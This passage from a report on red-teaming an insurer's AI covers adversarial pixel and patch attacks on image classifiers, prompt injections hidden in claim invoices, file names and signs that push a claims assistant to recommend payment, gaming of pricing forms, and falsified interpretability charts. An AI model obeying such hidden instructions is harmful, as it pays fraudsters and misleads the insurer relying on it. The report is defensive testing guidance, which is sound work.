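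If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, as is usual, a change of 0.010 is about two and a half of the 255 steps on an ordinary greyscale. With changes of that size, the model was about as accurate as a coin toss. A claimant who makes larger changes will fool the model more often, but a trained observer is also more likely to notice them.

The other attack was universal, meaning that one pattern of changes works on many pictures. This would suit a fraudster better, since they could reuse the pattern without recalculating it for each claim. Both attacks made the model classify benign tumours as malignant, in some cases with more confidence than it had in the correct classification.

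The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but its numbers are weak evidence about a working insurer. All twelve accuracies in the full table match a whole number of correct answers out of 123, such as 118 for the 95.9%. A test set of 123 images would be larger than the original set of 116 mammograms, so it probably contained rotated copies. If copies of the same mammogram were in both the training and test sets, the 97% would be a poor guide to accuracy on new patients.

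The reported figures are also inconsistent, because the overall accuracy on the test pictures is lower than the accuracy for both malignant tumours (97.7%) and benign ones (99.76%). The accuracy table also combines both kinds of error, although only a benign tumour classified as malignant would increase the payout.

The attackers also had full access to a model they had built themselves, and they did not test a real insurer's system. A claimant would rarely have such access, and an insurer can ask for other medical records. Amerirad and colleagues expect checks on the input data to work better when the image comes with more medical data.

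### Attacks on three medical models

An earlier and larger study gives better evidence on attackers with less access. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues trained separate models for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), which appeared in *Science* the following year.

| Test | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
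| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, full access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, made on another model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, made on another model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

The figures show model accuracy, so lower numbers mean more successful attacks. For the attacks made on another model, the researchers trained a second model of the same design, attacked it, and tried the results on the original. The attacks transferred well, especially for eye disease. The researchers called this black-box access, but it is grey-box under Amerirad and colleagues' definitions because the attackers knew the model's design. Someone who knows nothing about Tarn's estimator would probably find the attack harder.

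An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Ordinary patches cut from real medical images, used as a control, reduced accuracy much less, so the adversarial patches did more than cover part of the image.

Finlayson and colleagues describe several frauds that they label as hypothetical. In one, a dermatologist alters borderline images so that an insurer's model approves unnecessary surgery. In another, an insurer alters mildly positive eye scans to avoid paying for operations.

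One suggested defence is for the camera to store a digital fingerprint of each image as soon as it is taken, so that any later change to the file would be detectable. But this wouldn't protect against a patch on the lens, because the image would already be misleading when the camera took it.

Car photographs are probably harder to attack by altering pixels than medical scans are. Clinics take scans in standard positions and lighting, but customers photograph cars from any angle, and an app may shrink the file before it reaches the model. These changes can destroy the carefully calculated pixel pattern an attack depends on, so Tarn should test altered photographs after they go through its real upload process.

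### Has anyone fooled a claims tool with a sticker?

PropertyCasualty360's *'Adversarial machine learning' & other potential AI risks* says that a sticker on a car could trick an automated claims tool into misjudging damage, and attributes this to the reinsurer Swiss Re with the words "Swiss Re reported". The original text, Swiss Re's *AI getting hacked*, mentions the sticker in one sentence, as an example of a pattern that "leads an automated motor claims tool to misjudge damage". It does not describe a specific car, tool, experiment or claim.

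A footnote in the same passage mentions a real fraud in which two people tricked facial recognition in a government tax system and stole $77 million. That case shows that criminals do attack image-recognition systems, but it involved faces, not car damage.

Luciano, Cattaneo and Kenett (2023) also argue in *Adversarial AI in Insurance* that slightly altered photographs could inflate a car claim, but they do not test this. They cite an experiment in which graffiti on a stop sign made a model read it as a speed limit sign. That experiment and the medical patches make the sticker attack plausible, but Swiss Re only suggested it.

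Tarn's red team could test the idea on a scrapped car by photographing the same damage from several angles with no sticker, an ordinary sticker and a patterned one. If only the patterned sticker raises the estimate, they have found an adversarial patch. If both stickers raise it, the estimator may be mistaking stickers for damage, which could affect honest customers too.

### Instructions hidden in a claim

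In January 2023, Luciano and colleagues thought insurers' text-based systems were "quite sheltered, for the time being" from attack. The prompt injection experiments described earlier have since overturned that view for systems built on language models.

A false invoice and a hidden instruction can appear in the same claim file, so testers need to separate their effects. They can run the claim once unchanged and once with only the instruction removed. If the assistant recommends payment both times, the false invoice was enough on its own. If it recommends payment only when the instruction is present, it is following the hidden instruction.

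An estimator that only calculates a cost from pixels can't follow written instructions. A newer one built on a language model might, so Tarn should repeat these tests if its vendor changes the design. The red team could list every place a claimant can put text that the model might read, including file names, captions, photographed signs and the name of a garage, and try a harmless instruction in each.

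### A test plan for Tarn's damage estimator

Tarn's testers first need photographs of damaged cars whose repair costs are known. With the owners' permission, they could photograph cars waiting for repair at garages Tarn already uses and record the final bill for each. They can use these photographs as honest claims and as the starting point for manipulated ones.

| Test material | What to measure |
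|---|---|
| 300 honest claims, including dark, blurred and brightened photographs | Error in the estimate, and the share sent to a person |
| 100 repeats of paid claims, plus 100 new claims with similar damage | Repeats caught, and honest claims wrongly matched |
| 300 edited or generated photographs from several generators | Fakes paid, and the amount |
| 100 pairs of original and altered photographs | Change in the estimate for each pair |
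| Stored documents and signs, with and without instructions | Change in the recommended payment |
| Several photographs of one dent | Whether Tarn pays for it more than once |

Tarn should report results for generated photographs separately for each generator. At the detection rates Tan and colleagues measured, the general models would catch about 79% of fakes if four-fifths came from Qwen-Image-Plus and the rest from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They would catch about 6% if a fraudster used only Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Tarn should also add fakes from new generators regularly.

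The red team then looks for methods that aren't in the table, using the two-stage exercise described earlier. In the second stage, the testers can see the estimates and ask the vendor about the model's design. They should aim for an estimate that exceeds the true repair cost by a set amount, such as £2,000, because a method that adds only £5 may not be worth fixing.

Tarn also needs to test the handlers who review claims. It could tell them that test claims will appear over the next few months, without identifying them. Half the handlers would see the model's estimate before looking at the photographs, and half would write down their own figure first. If the first group approves more of the inflated claims, the estimate is influencing their judgement, and Tarn could hide it until they have given their own.

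Reviewers also have limited time. If Tarn receives 10,000 claims a month and sends 5% to a person who spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take about 83 hours. If a detector flagged a third of honest photographs, the reviews would take more than 500 hours, and reviewers would probably start approving flagged claims without looking closely.

A limit on each claim doesn't stop a gang from making many small claims. If Tarn automatically pays claims of up to £500 and allows two a year on each policy, a gang with 40 policies could take £40,000. A yearly limit of £2,000 for each bank account would force the gang to use 20 accounts to take that much. The testers should submit a series of claims just under the claim limit, from different policies but with the same account or garage, and record how many Tarn pays before somebody notices.

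Random inspections help even when nobody can recognise a fake, though they work mainly against repeated fraud. If Tarn inspects one small claim in twenty at random, a driver who invents a single dent has a 95% chance of avoiding inspection, while a gang that submits 80 such claims has less than a 2% chance of avoiding inspection on all of them.

To avoid real payments on test claims, most tests should run on a copy of the system with a dummy payment tool that records payments without sending them. Test claims for human review are riskier because they go into the handlers' live queue. Tarn could give these claims reference numbers that the real payment system always rejects, then submit one and confirm that no money moves before submitting the rest. At the end of each day, somebody outside the test team should compare the test claims with the payments made.

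After testing, Tarn must also remove the test claims from its records. If they stay, the vendor might train the next estimator on invented damage, or an investigator might add a tester's name to a fraud register. Tarn should store the photographs and correct answers separately. Its engineers can use some for regression tests, while the rest stay hidden for the next release.

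## How are pricing models tested for manipulation?

Someone can get a cheaper quote from Tarn's pricing model by entering 6,000 miles a year instead of 11,000, without altering pixels or hiding instructions. The attacker is often an ordinary customer, or a broker filling in the form for one. The model then calculates the right price for the details entered, but those details don't describe the real driver.

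Forged claim evidence costs Tarn money when it pays the claim, whereas false answers on application forms can cost it a little every year on each of thousands of policies. If 10,000 customers each pay £100 a year too little, Tarn loses £1 million a year. Luciano and colleagues point out that the insurer will also set aside too little money for future claims, because its drivers are less safe than its records show.

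People change their answers when they think money depends on them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study from Indonesia in which officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people underreported owning one by 16%, apparently to look poorer.

### What a false answer is worth

Strategic adaptation can be written as a formula. Suppose a customer's true answers are x, the answers they give are x′, and P is the premium. The customer chooses the x′ that makes this as large as possible:

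P(x) − P(x′) − c(x, x′)

The first two terms are the saving, and c represents the drawbacks of changing or faking the answers, which include effort, discomfort about lying, and the risk that Tarn finds out and refuses a claim.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, use a simple version. Each unit of misstatement saves a fixed amount b, and misstating by m units costs ½cm², where c is now a fixed number for each question. Doubling a lie therefore quadruples its cost, which is reasonable if big lies are much easier to catch. The customer's net gain, bm − ½cm², is largest when m = b/c, and Tarn then loses b²/c in premium.

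Here are two questions from Tarn's form, with invented numbers:

| | Yearly mileage | Years without a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per unit (b) | £20 per 1,000 miles | £50 per year |
| Cost of misstating (c) | 4 | 120 |
| Most profitable misstatement (b/c) | 5,000 miles | 0.4 years |
| Premium Tarn loses (b²/c) | £100 | £21 |
| Customer's gain after costs | £50 | £10 |

Misstating claim-free years is costly because Tarn can check them with the previous insurer. The form accepts only whole years, so the smallest possible exaggeration is one year. That would save this customer £50 but cost them £60, so they would tell the truth.

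By the formula, testers should probe mileage first, even though claim-free years earn a larger discount. The costs are guesses, but misstating mileage would have to be nearly five times as costly for Tarn to lose the same amount on both questions.

Tarn can turn this into a regression test by storing pairs of applications, one true and one with a false answer, and pricing both after every tariff change. The test should record how much the false answer saves, since a pass or fail result wouldn't show that a lie had become more profitable. If Tarn raises the price of 1,000 miles from £20 to £30, the best misstatement grows to 7,500 miles and the loss rises from £100 to £225. A red team would look for lies that aren't in the stored pairs, such as two false answers that together earn a bigger discount than they do separately.

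The harm from understated mileage comes from differences between customers. If every customer understated their mileage by 5,000 miles, Tarn could add £100 to every premium and lose nothing. If only half do, and Tarn adds £50 to every premium to cover the loss, the honest half overpay by £50 and the other half still underpay by £50.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested their approach with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where lenders offer small loans based on how applicants use their phones. Financial rules prevented the researchers from lending, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people based on it.

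The researchers first estimated c, which measures how hard it is for people to change each behavior. To do this, they randomly varied the behavior the app rewarded and the size of the payment. In a given week, the app might offer someone 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. People could easily send more texts, but making more calls was harder. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to shift than simple averages.

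The app then offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the user had a certain trait, such as a high income. One set of scoring rules came from a standard method that assumes people will keep behaving as before. The other, "strategy-robust" set was built by using the estimated costs to predict how people would respond, then choosing the weights that would work best after they responded. Some participants saw the scoring formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. Others knew only which trait the app was looking for.

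The standard rules had a typical payment error of $3.78 when the formula was hidden and $4.64 when it was disclosed, an increase of 23%. The strategy-robust rules had an error of $4.13 when disclosed, 9.3% above that of the hidden standard rules. The difference between the two disclosed versions is unlikely to be due to chance when all the traits are pooled, but it could be for income alone.

The method depends on good estimates of what manipulation costs, which people aren't very good at guessing. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and research staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Tarn's underwriters might do better in their own field, but Tarn should still check their guesses, for example by comparing stated mileages with odometer readings from claims.

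An insurer usually prices each customer once a year, so it can't observe how the same person responds to a series of weekly payments. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) re-estimated the costs using one randomly chosen week of payments per person. Averaged over many such draws, the estimates were almost identical to the original ones, but a company with only one draw would get noisier estimates.

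### Learning the tariff from quotes

Tarn doesn't publish its pricing formula, but its website prices any set of answers in seconds. Suppose the form has 20 questions with five possible answers each. Trying every combination would take about 95 trillion quotes. But if each answer affects the price separately, 81 quotes are enough, one for a starting profile and 80 that each change a single answer. A program could collect them quickly, and a driver could try three or four by hand.

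Lenders have already faced this problem. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months, worked out its algorithm, and took $30,000 in one day. An insurer's quotes reveal more than a lender's decisions because each gives an exact price, and customers can get them without buying anything.

Keeping the formula secret helped in Kenya. When participants didn't know the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the app rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they had the formula and the calculator. But Tarn's quote page works much like that calculator, so Tarn is probably closer to disclosure than to secrecy.

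Companies often combine secrecy with retraining, refitting the model as customers' behavior changes. In one of the researchers' simulations, the model never stabilized. It gave a feature a large weight, people manipulated that feature, the refitted model gave it almost no weight, people stopped, and the next version gave it a large weight again. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining performed almost as well as the strategy-robust method after about four rounds, then got worse. If Tarn refits its tariff once a year, it would take four years to reach that point.

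Tarn's red team could take one fictional driver and record the lowest price it can get with a false profile after 10, 100 and 1,000 quotes. A limit on quotes may be worth having if the saving rises from £20 with ten quotes to £300 with a thousand, but it will achieve little if the saving rises only from £80 to £90. The testers should also include honest shoppers, who often ask for several quotes while deciding how much of any damage to pay themselves. Tarn could also store the answers given for each car and question a mileage that drops after the first quote.

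From these tests, Tarn would learn how much a determined customer could save by probing quotes, but not how many customers do this. Neither the Kenyan experiment nor the discussion by Luciano and colleagues measures what quote probing costs an actual insurer.

### Should an insurer drop the questions that are easy to fake?

Removing the mileage question would stop people from lying about mileage, but would also make prices less accurate. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) finds that dropping a feature only because it is easy to manipulate is generally a mistake.

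The main example is Medicare Advantage, a US programme in which the government pays private insurers to cover older people. The government pays more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses, so insurers gain by reporting extra diagnoses, which is called upcoding. An official advisory body projected that upcoding would cost the government $40 billion in 2025. The agency that runs the programme has responded by removing some diagnoses, including angina, from its payment formula and by giving diabetes the same weight with or without complications.

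Kaur and colleagues show that the best set of features depends on how well each one predicts, how easy it is to manipulate, and what else is in the model. In one example with four features, the most predictive was also the easiest to manipulate. The best model left it out but kept a closely related feature that was harder to change. In another example, two easily manipulated features were worth keeping with smaller weights. This worked because both were about equally easy to manipulate, and ridge regression, the standard technique for shrinking weights, uses a single setting for all the weights.

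Tarn could replace the customer's own mileage figure with one recorded at the car's annual inspection. Where no such record exists, it could halve the price of 1,000 miles to £10, which would cut the loss in the earlier example from £100 to £25. But an honest driver who covers 5,000 miles less than average would then save £50 instead of £100. Alternatively, Tarn could ask for a photograph of the odometer. If that doubled the cost of lying, the loss would fall only to £50, but honest drivers would keep their full discount. Kaur and colleagues also suggest targeted audits to raise the cost of manipulation.

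The theory covers models that add up weighted features, and the healthcare case study used simulated upcoding. The research is useful for deciding what to test, but Tarn would still have to find out how its own customers respond.

### Which brokers or insurers should be audited first?

A broker who submits hundreds of applications can do more damage than any one customer. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, developed a method for choosing which organisations to audit, again with Medicare Advantage in mind. They assume that an insurer chooses the share of members it reports as having a diagnosis, d, to maximise:

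R(d) − λc(d − d*)

Here d* is the true share, R is the government's payment, and c is the cost of exaggerating. The number λ measures how reluctant the insurer is to exaggerate, so the insurers that exaggerate most have the lowest λ.

An auditor sees the reported rate of illness, d, but not the true rate, d*, and so can't calculate λ. In one example, an insurer with a true rate of 5% reports 10%, while another with a true rate of 12% reports about 14%. The second insurer reports more illness but exaggerates much less. Auditing the insurers that report the most illness would punish insurers for covering sicker people.

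Chang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the auditor can still rank the insurers by λ. A program learns how often each insurer reports diabetes in patients of a given age, sex and medical history, then predicts what each would have reported for the other insurers' patients. If one insurer would have reported more diabetes than another among the same people, it ranks as more likely to be gaming the system.

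In a test on artificial data with 20 organisations whose members differed a lot, the method found an average of 86% of the five worst offenders with seven audits. A standard method that looks for unusual records found 52%, and picking at random would find 35%. When the organisations had similar members, the new method lost its advantage.

The test on real data is much weaker. Private insurers' claims data are hard to obtain, so Chang and colleagues used records of 37,893 people whose healthcare providers the government pays directly. They treated each US state as one organisation and ranked the states by how readily providers diagnosed diabetes. States ranked as worse offenders tended to have more for-profit providers, which earlier research had linked to upcoding. But they compared the ranking with 104 statistics about the states, and only one of the five strongest positive correlations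 was statistically significant. With that many comparisons, about five would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The study therefore doesn't show that the method can identify dishonest insurers.

Tarn could still use the idea to compare brokers. If one broker's customers state 2,000 fewer miles than similar customers elsewhere, Tarn might check 50 of their odometers. It shouldn't accuse the broker based on the ranking alone, because the method treats every unexplained difference as gaming. For example, a broker who sells mainly to retired people would look dishonest if Tarn didn't record employment. Chang and colleagues recommend running the method alongside existing audits for a while without acting on its results.

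### Honest changes and telematics

A customer who stops commuting by car and then reports a lower mileage has also changed an answer to get a better price. Tarn should welcome this, since the customer will probably have fewer accidents. The models described so far don't cover such cases because they assume that changing a feature doesn't change the true outcome. That assumption also fails in an example from Björkegren and colleagues, in which a student learns something by preparing for a test.

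| What the driver does | Is the answer true? | Does the risk fall? |
|---|---|---|
| States 5,000 fewer miles but drives as before | No | No |
| Drives 5,000 fewer miles | Yes | Yes |
| Rents a garage to get the discount | Yes | Partly |
| Brakes gently only while Tarn is scoring them | Yes | Only for that period |

A driver can answer truthfully and still get the wrong price. Suppose drivers with garages cost Tarn £60 a year less in claims, so Tarn gives them a £60 discount. Perhaps only £20 of that saving comes from garages preventing some thefts, and the other £40 comes from garage owners living on quieter streets. A driver on a busy street who rents a garage then gets £60 off, though the garage reduces expected claims by only £20.

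Tarn can estimate the garage discount's effect by advertising it to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves' later claims. If more people in the half that saw the advertising report having a garage but claims don't fall, Tarn is paying for false answers or for a change that does little good. Inspecting some of the reported garages would show which is happening.

In telematics, a phone app or a device in the car records driving, and the insurer uses the data to set the premium. This removes some opportunities to lie, but a driver can still improve the score by driving better or by interfering with the recording. To tell these apart, Tarn's testers could fit 40 cars with a second recorder that doesn't affect the price, and ask half the drivers to get the best score they can in a month. If both recordings improve, the drivers have changed how they drive, but if only the app's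 recording improves, they have interfered with it. The testers should leave the second recorder running after the month ends, in case the drivers go back to their old habits.

The Kenyan experiment also relied on phone data, and its results suggest that Tarn should test each telematics measure separately. On Björkegren and colleagues' scale, the estimated cost of manipulation ranged from 0.03 for sending a text to 184 billion for the share of time spent near the study centre. The second figure probably reflects that payments hardly changed where people went. The experiment didn't measure driving, so it doesn't show whether hard braking is easier to manipulate than night-time mileage.

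### When the insurer manipulates the evidence

A pricing model can also mislead the people who supervise the insurer. Supervisors often can't read a complicated model directly, so they look at charts of how it behaves. One such chart, the partial dependence plot, shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. To draw the point for age 20, a program sets the age in every driver's record to 20, leaves everything else alone, and averages the model's predictions. It then repeats this for the other ages.

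Some of the altered records are impossible, such as a 20-year-old who has held a licence for 40 years. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) used these records to falsify the plots. They trained a program to recognise unrealistic records, then made the model give those records whatever predictions would produce the plot they wanted. Realistic records mostly kept their original predictions.

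Suppose a model predicts 0.30 claims a year for realistic 20-year-olds, and the insurer wants the chart to show 0.15, the average for all drivers. If three-quarters of the altered records are unrealistic, the model can predict 0.10 for those. The average is then 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15. The chart shows no effect of age, but real 20-year-olds still pay premiums based on 0.30 claims a year.

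Xin and colleagues built a model of claim frequency from 99,918 French motor insurance records, then flattened its plots for driver age and vehicle value at the same time. The age plot was easy to flatten because age is closely correlated with how long someone has held a licence. But the attack also worked on artificial data with only weakly related features, where it preserved 92% of the original predictions.

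Under guidance for US state supervisors, insurers should provide charts of this kind for some complex pricing models. An insurer could charge older drivers more while showing its supervisor a chart in which age appears to have no effect on price. Xin and colleagues demonstrated the method on a model they built themselves, so their work is not evidence that any insurer has done this. But they advise supervisors not to accept these charts as proof that a model treats groups fairly.

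A supervisor can make the trick harder by asking for a separate line for every driver instead of only the average. When Xin and colleagues drew all the lines for a model of criminal reoffending, the false predictions stood out, but drawing only the 10th and 90th percentiles largely hid them. The attack also assumes that the supervisor can't inspect the model's code.

A supervisor can also request quotes for realistic pairs of drivers, such as a 45-year-old and a 75-year-old who have the same car, address and claims history and have each held a licence for 25 years. The attack does not change most predictions for realistic drivers, so any effect of age on price should still appear. The supervisor should submit these requests through the ordinary quote page, because an insurer that recognised them could falsify the quotes too.

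## Do laws and supervisors require red teaming?

Laws and supervisors generally don't require red teaming of an insurer's own AI. US rules on insurers' AI call for testing, but they leave the method open or focus on unfair discrimination. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but not insurers that use those models.

### United States

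American states supervise insurers separately and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which takes effect only where a state issues it. InsureReinsure counted 24 states that had issued it by August 2025. It also found that neither the bulletin nor the New York and Colorado rules specifically mandated red teaming, and the wording of the rules supports that reading.

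Wisconsin's version of the bulletin, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, 2025), expects every insurer to have a written programme for managing AI. It "encourages the development and use of verification and testing methods" to find errors and bias. It lists robustness among the things to assess and calls for "validating, testing, and retesting as necessary". An insurer can do this without anyone playing an attacker, by comparing a model's results on unseen data with its results in use or by checking the model's results against expert judgement.

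The bulletin is mainly meant to prevent decisions that harm consumers and break insurance rules. If Tarn's assistant wrongly refuses an honest claim, that may be such a decision, but a £2,000 payment to a fraudster is not. A hidden instruction that made the assistant reveal another customer's file would be more relevant, because the bulletin also covers protecting private information.

New York's Circular Letter No. 7 applies to underwriting and pricing, so it would cover Tarn's pricing model but not its claims assistant. According to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024), the state expects insurers to analyse their systems for unlawful discrimination and demonstrate "actuarial validity", which roughly means showing that the data and model help predict risk. A mileage question could pass that test even if half of Tarn's customers understated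 their mileage, because the stated figures would still predict claims to some extent. New York's separate cybersecurity regulation requires penetration testing of a company's information systems at least once a year, but it covers those systems in general, so a tester could spend the whole exercise on Tarn's network without sending the claims assistant an invoice.

Colorado extended a binding regulation to private car insurers in October 2025. It covers models that use outside consumer data such as credit scores, location or telematics. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to check whether these models "potentially result in unfair discrimination with respect to race", and to correct any discrimination that state-prescribed tests reveal. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) advised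 insurers that September to watch for forthcoming guidance on those tests. Since July 2026, car insurers have had to file a yearly compliance report of at most ten pages, signed by an officer. Penalties include fines and the loss of a licence.

Tarn can't detect racial discrimination by replaying doctored invoices, but a fix for invoice fraud can cause it. Suppose Tarn stops a series of false invoices by having a model flag claims from certain postcodes. The stored attacks now fail, but honest customers in those areas wait longer for their money, and they may belong disproportionately to one ethnic group. Tarn should therefore rerun its discrimination tests after a fix like this.

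### What examiners ask

The NAIC has also been drafting the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a questionnaire for state examiners. Twelve states began trying it out in March 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that it is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

Version 5.0 of NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, included in the papers for a meeting on 31 August (NAIC, 2026), asks whether the people who validate and test a system are "independent from development". It also asks how the insurer tests vendors' systems and when it last tested each high-risk model. Its examples of what to test for include accuracy, drift and unfair discrimination. No question mentions red teaming or adversarial testing, and the staff's list of changes doesn't include such a question either. NAIC planned two rounds of public comment before considering version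 7.0 for adoption at its autumn meeting.

Tarn could answer several of these questions with its regression suite alone. For example, if the suite ran last night, Tarn could give yesterday's date as the date of its last test. To find out whether anyone had looked for new failures, an examiner would have to add a question, which the supplement allows.

In comments to the NAIC on an earlier draft, the American Council of Life Insurers suggested a separate questionnaire for financial examinations, focused on a company's operations and financial strength. Questions about manipulation would fit well there, since the insurer bears the direct loss when its model overpays.

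Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers, described more demanding evidence to the same regulators in August 2026. For a system that can act on its own, Imsirovic would look at whether the company has tested the system's permissions, logs its actions, and can stop it and return to a safe state. Imsirovic also said that when asked about governance, insurers most often point to a human in the loop, usually in conversation and with few supporting documents.

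California is surveying insurers about their AI systems, governance and vendors, with answers due on 30 December 2026. The state will use the answers to decide whether it needs further safeguards or guidance, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

### European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health insurance, but not for car or home insurance. A high-risk system must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, its provider must also take measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data.

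This duty requires a result but doesn't prescribe a method. A life insurer whose model resisted 500 stored attacks and then failed against the first new one would struggle to show that the model was resilient. It is less clear whether the duty covers a smoker who ticks "non-smoker", because the model then works correctly on a false answer.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as insurance pricing. An insurer should check the amended text before relying on either date.

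The Act's explicit duty to attack a model applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Systemic risks are large-scale harms, such as help with making weapons. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce those risks. A developer could fully meet this duty without testing whether a repair invoice can trigger a payment.

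For motor and property insurers, the more relevant document is the August 2025 opinion on AI governance from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) to national supervisors. It explains how existing insurance law applies to insurance AI that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. EIOPA asks insurers to assess each system's risk, then apply proportionate measures on data, record-keeping, fairness, explanation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The opinion doesn't require red teaming. The EU rules closest to a red-teaming requirement for insurers are those on threat-led penetration testing, described earlier, but these tests needn't focus on AI.

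The table shows how far a clean run of Tarn's known-attack suite would go under each set of rules, if Tarn did business there.

| Rule | Which of Tarn's systems it covers | Would a passed suite be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | All three | No, but it could be part of the evidence on robustness |
| New York's circular letter | Pricing model | No, because it measures neither discrimination nor actuarial validity |
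| Colorado's regulation | Any model that uses outside consumer data | No, because it doesn't measure racial discrimination |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | None, unless Tarn sells life or health cover | Probably not, because new attacks may still work |
| AI Act, most capable models | Possibly the model behind the claims assistant, which its developer must test | Probably not, because the developer must also identify risks |
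| EIOPA's opinion | All three | Perhaps for a minor tool, but hardly for one that pays claims |

### Can an insurer rely on its vendor's red-team report?

The insurer usually remains legally responsible for a system it buys. Under Colorado's regulation, "the insurer remains responsible" for meeting the requirements when it uses a vendor. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the NAIC bulletin puts no direct duties on vendors. The NAIC is working on a separate framework for outside pricing and underwriting models. The framework could require vendors to hand over validation records and change logs, but PYMNTS reports that insurers would still have to validate, test and monitor the models.

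There is also a technical reason, which is that the vendor tested a different system. Suppose the vendor of Tarn's claims assistant reports that a hidden instruction failed in all 300 runs. By the formula for clean runs, the instruction's success rate in that setup is probably below 1%. But the tested version could only draft replies. Tarn then connects the assistant to the payment tool, gives it ten years of claims letters and tells it to trust invoices from approved garages. A fraudster can now put an approved garage's name at the top of a false invoice. The vendor couldn't have tested this attack because its version had no list of approved garages, so the 1% figure doesn't apply to the attack.

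Test results can change even when the model stays the same. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attempted multi-step cyberattacks. When the institute raised the amount of text a model could process per attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), performance improved by 59% without retraining. Imsirovic concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment.

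A vendor's report is still useful if it gives the model version, the testers' access, the number of attempts and which filters were on. Tarn could ask for the attacks, replay them on its own setup, and focus its red team on whatever it has added. The Wisconsin bulletin suggests putting audit rights in contracts "where appropriate and available". But they may not be available. Imsirovic said testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than other controls, and Sullivan & Cromwell describe concerns that smaller insurers lack the market power to make vendors comply.

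### Can the findings stay confidential?

A red-team report describes working attacks and may show that a company knew about a fault before it caused harm. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, even from someone suing it. InsureReinsure explains that this privilege can cover red teaming, but not automatically. Lawyers should directly help plan, run and analyse the exercise, and its primary purpose must be legal advice. InsureReinsure also mentions a separate privilege for insurers' reviews of their own compliance, citing an Illinois statute.

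These conditions are hard to combine with good engineering. If Tarn red teams every major release and turns the findings into regression tests, that is ordinary product work, and its claim of privilege would probably be weak. Its claim would be stronger for an exercise that lawyers commission after a suspected breach, but the engineers may then see only part of the findings. Privilege also protects communications, not the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo about the triple payment for one dent may be privileged, but Tarn can't hide the triple payment itself just by telling its lawyer about it.

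Under the Wisconsin bulletin, examiners may request documents on validation, testing and auditing. InsureReinsure itself advises insurers to document their red teaming because the records will help them respond to regulators. An insurer that follows this advice may have to give up some of the secrecy that privilege offers.

Giving a report to an examiner doesn't make it public. The NAIC's draft promises confidentiality, but only "consistent with the requesting state's relevant authority", so the protection depends on state law. Insurers also worry about what the supervisor will do with the answers. Mondaq's *What to Do If You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* describes a request under the pilot as partly "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that may influence what examiners look into later. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reported that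 trade groups heavily criticised the project before the pilot began.

The US government faces a similar problem with AI developers. In November 2026, officials from President Trump's AI task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that companies would be more willing to report critical incidents (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). A month earlier, the task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report and resolve security incidents. The new advice doesn't cover insurers' red-team findings, and it is too early to tell whether it will lead to more reports.

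Tarn could reduce the conflict by keeping two documents. One would be a factual record for examiners, with the threat model, number of attempts, success rate, fix and retest date, but not the text of the attacks. The other would contain the lawyers' advice on what Tarn might owe and to whom.

### Should red teaming be compulsory?

An insurer already has a reason to look for fraud against itself because it pays for any fraud it misses, which weakens the case for a general red-teaming mandate. The case is stronger where other people bear the loss, such as a customer whose medical file leaks or an honest claimant rejected by a badly designed fraud check.

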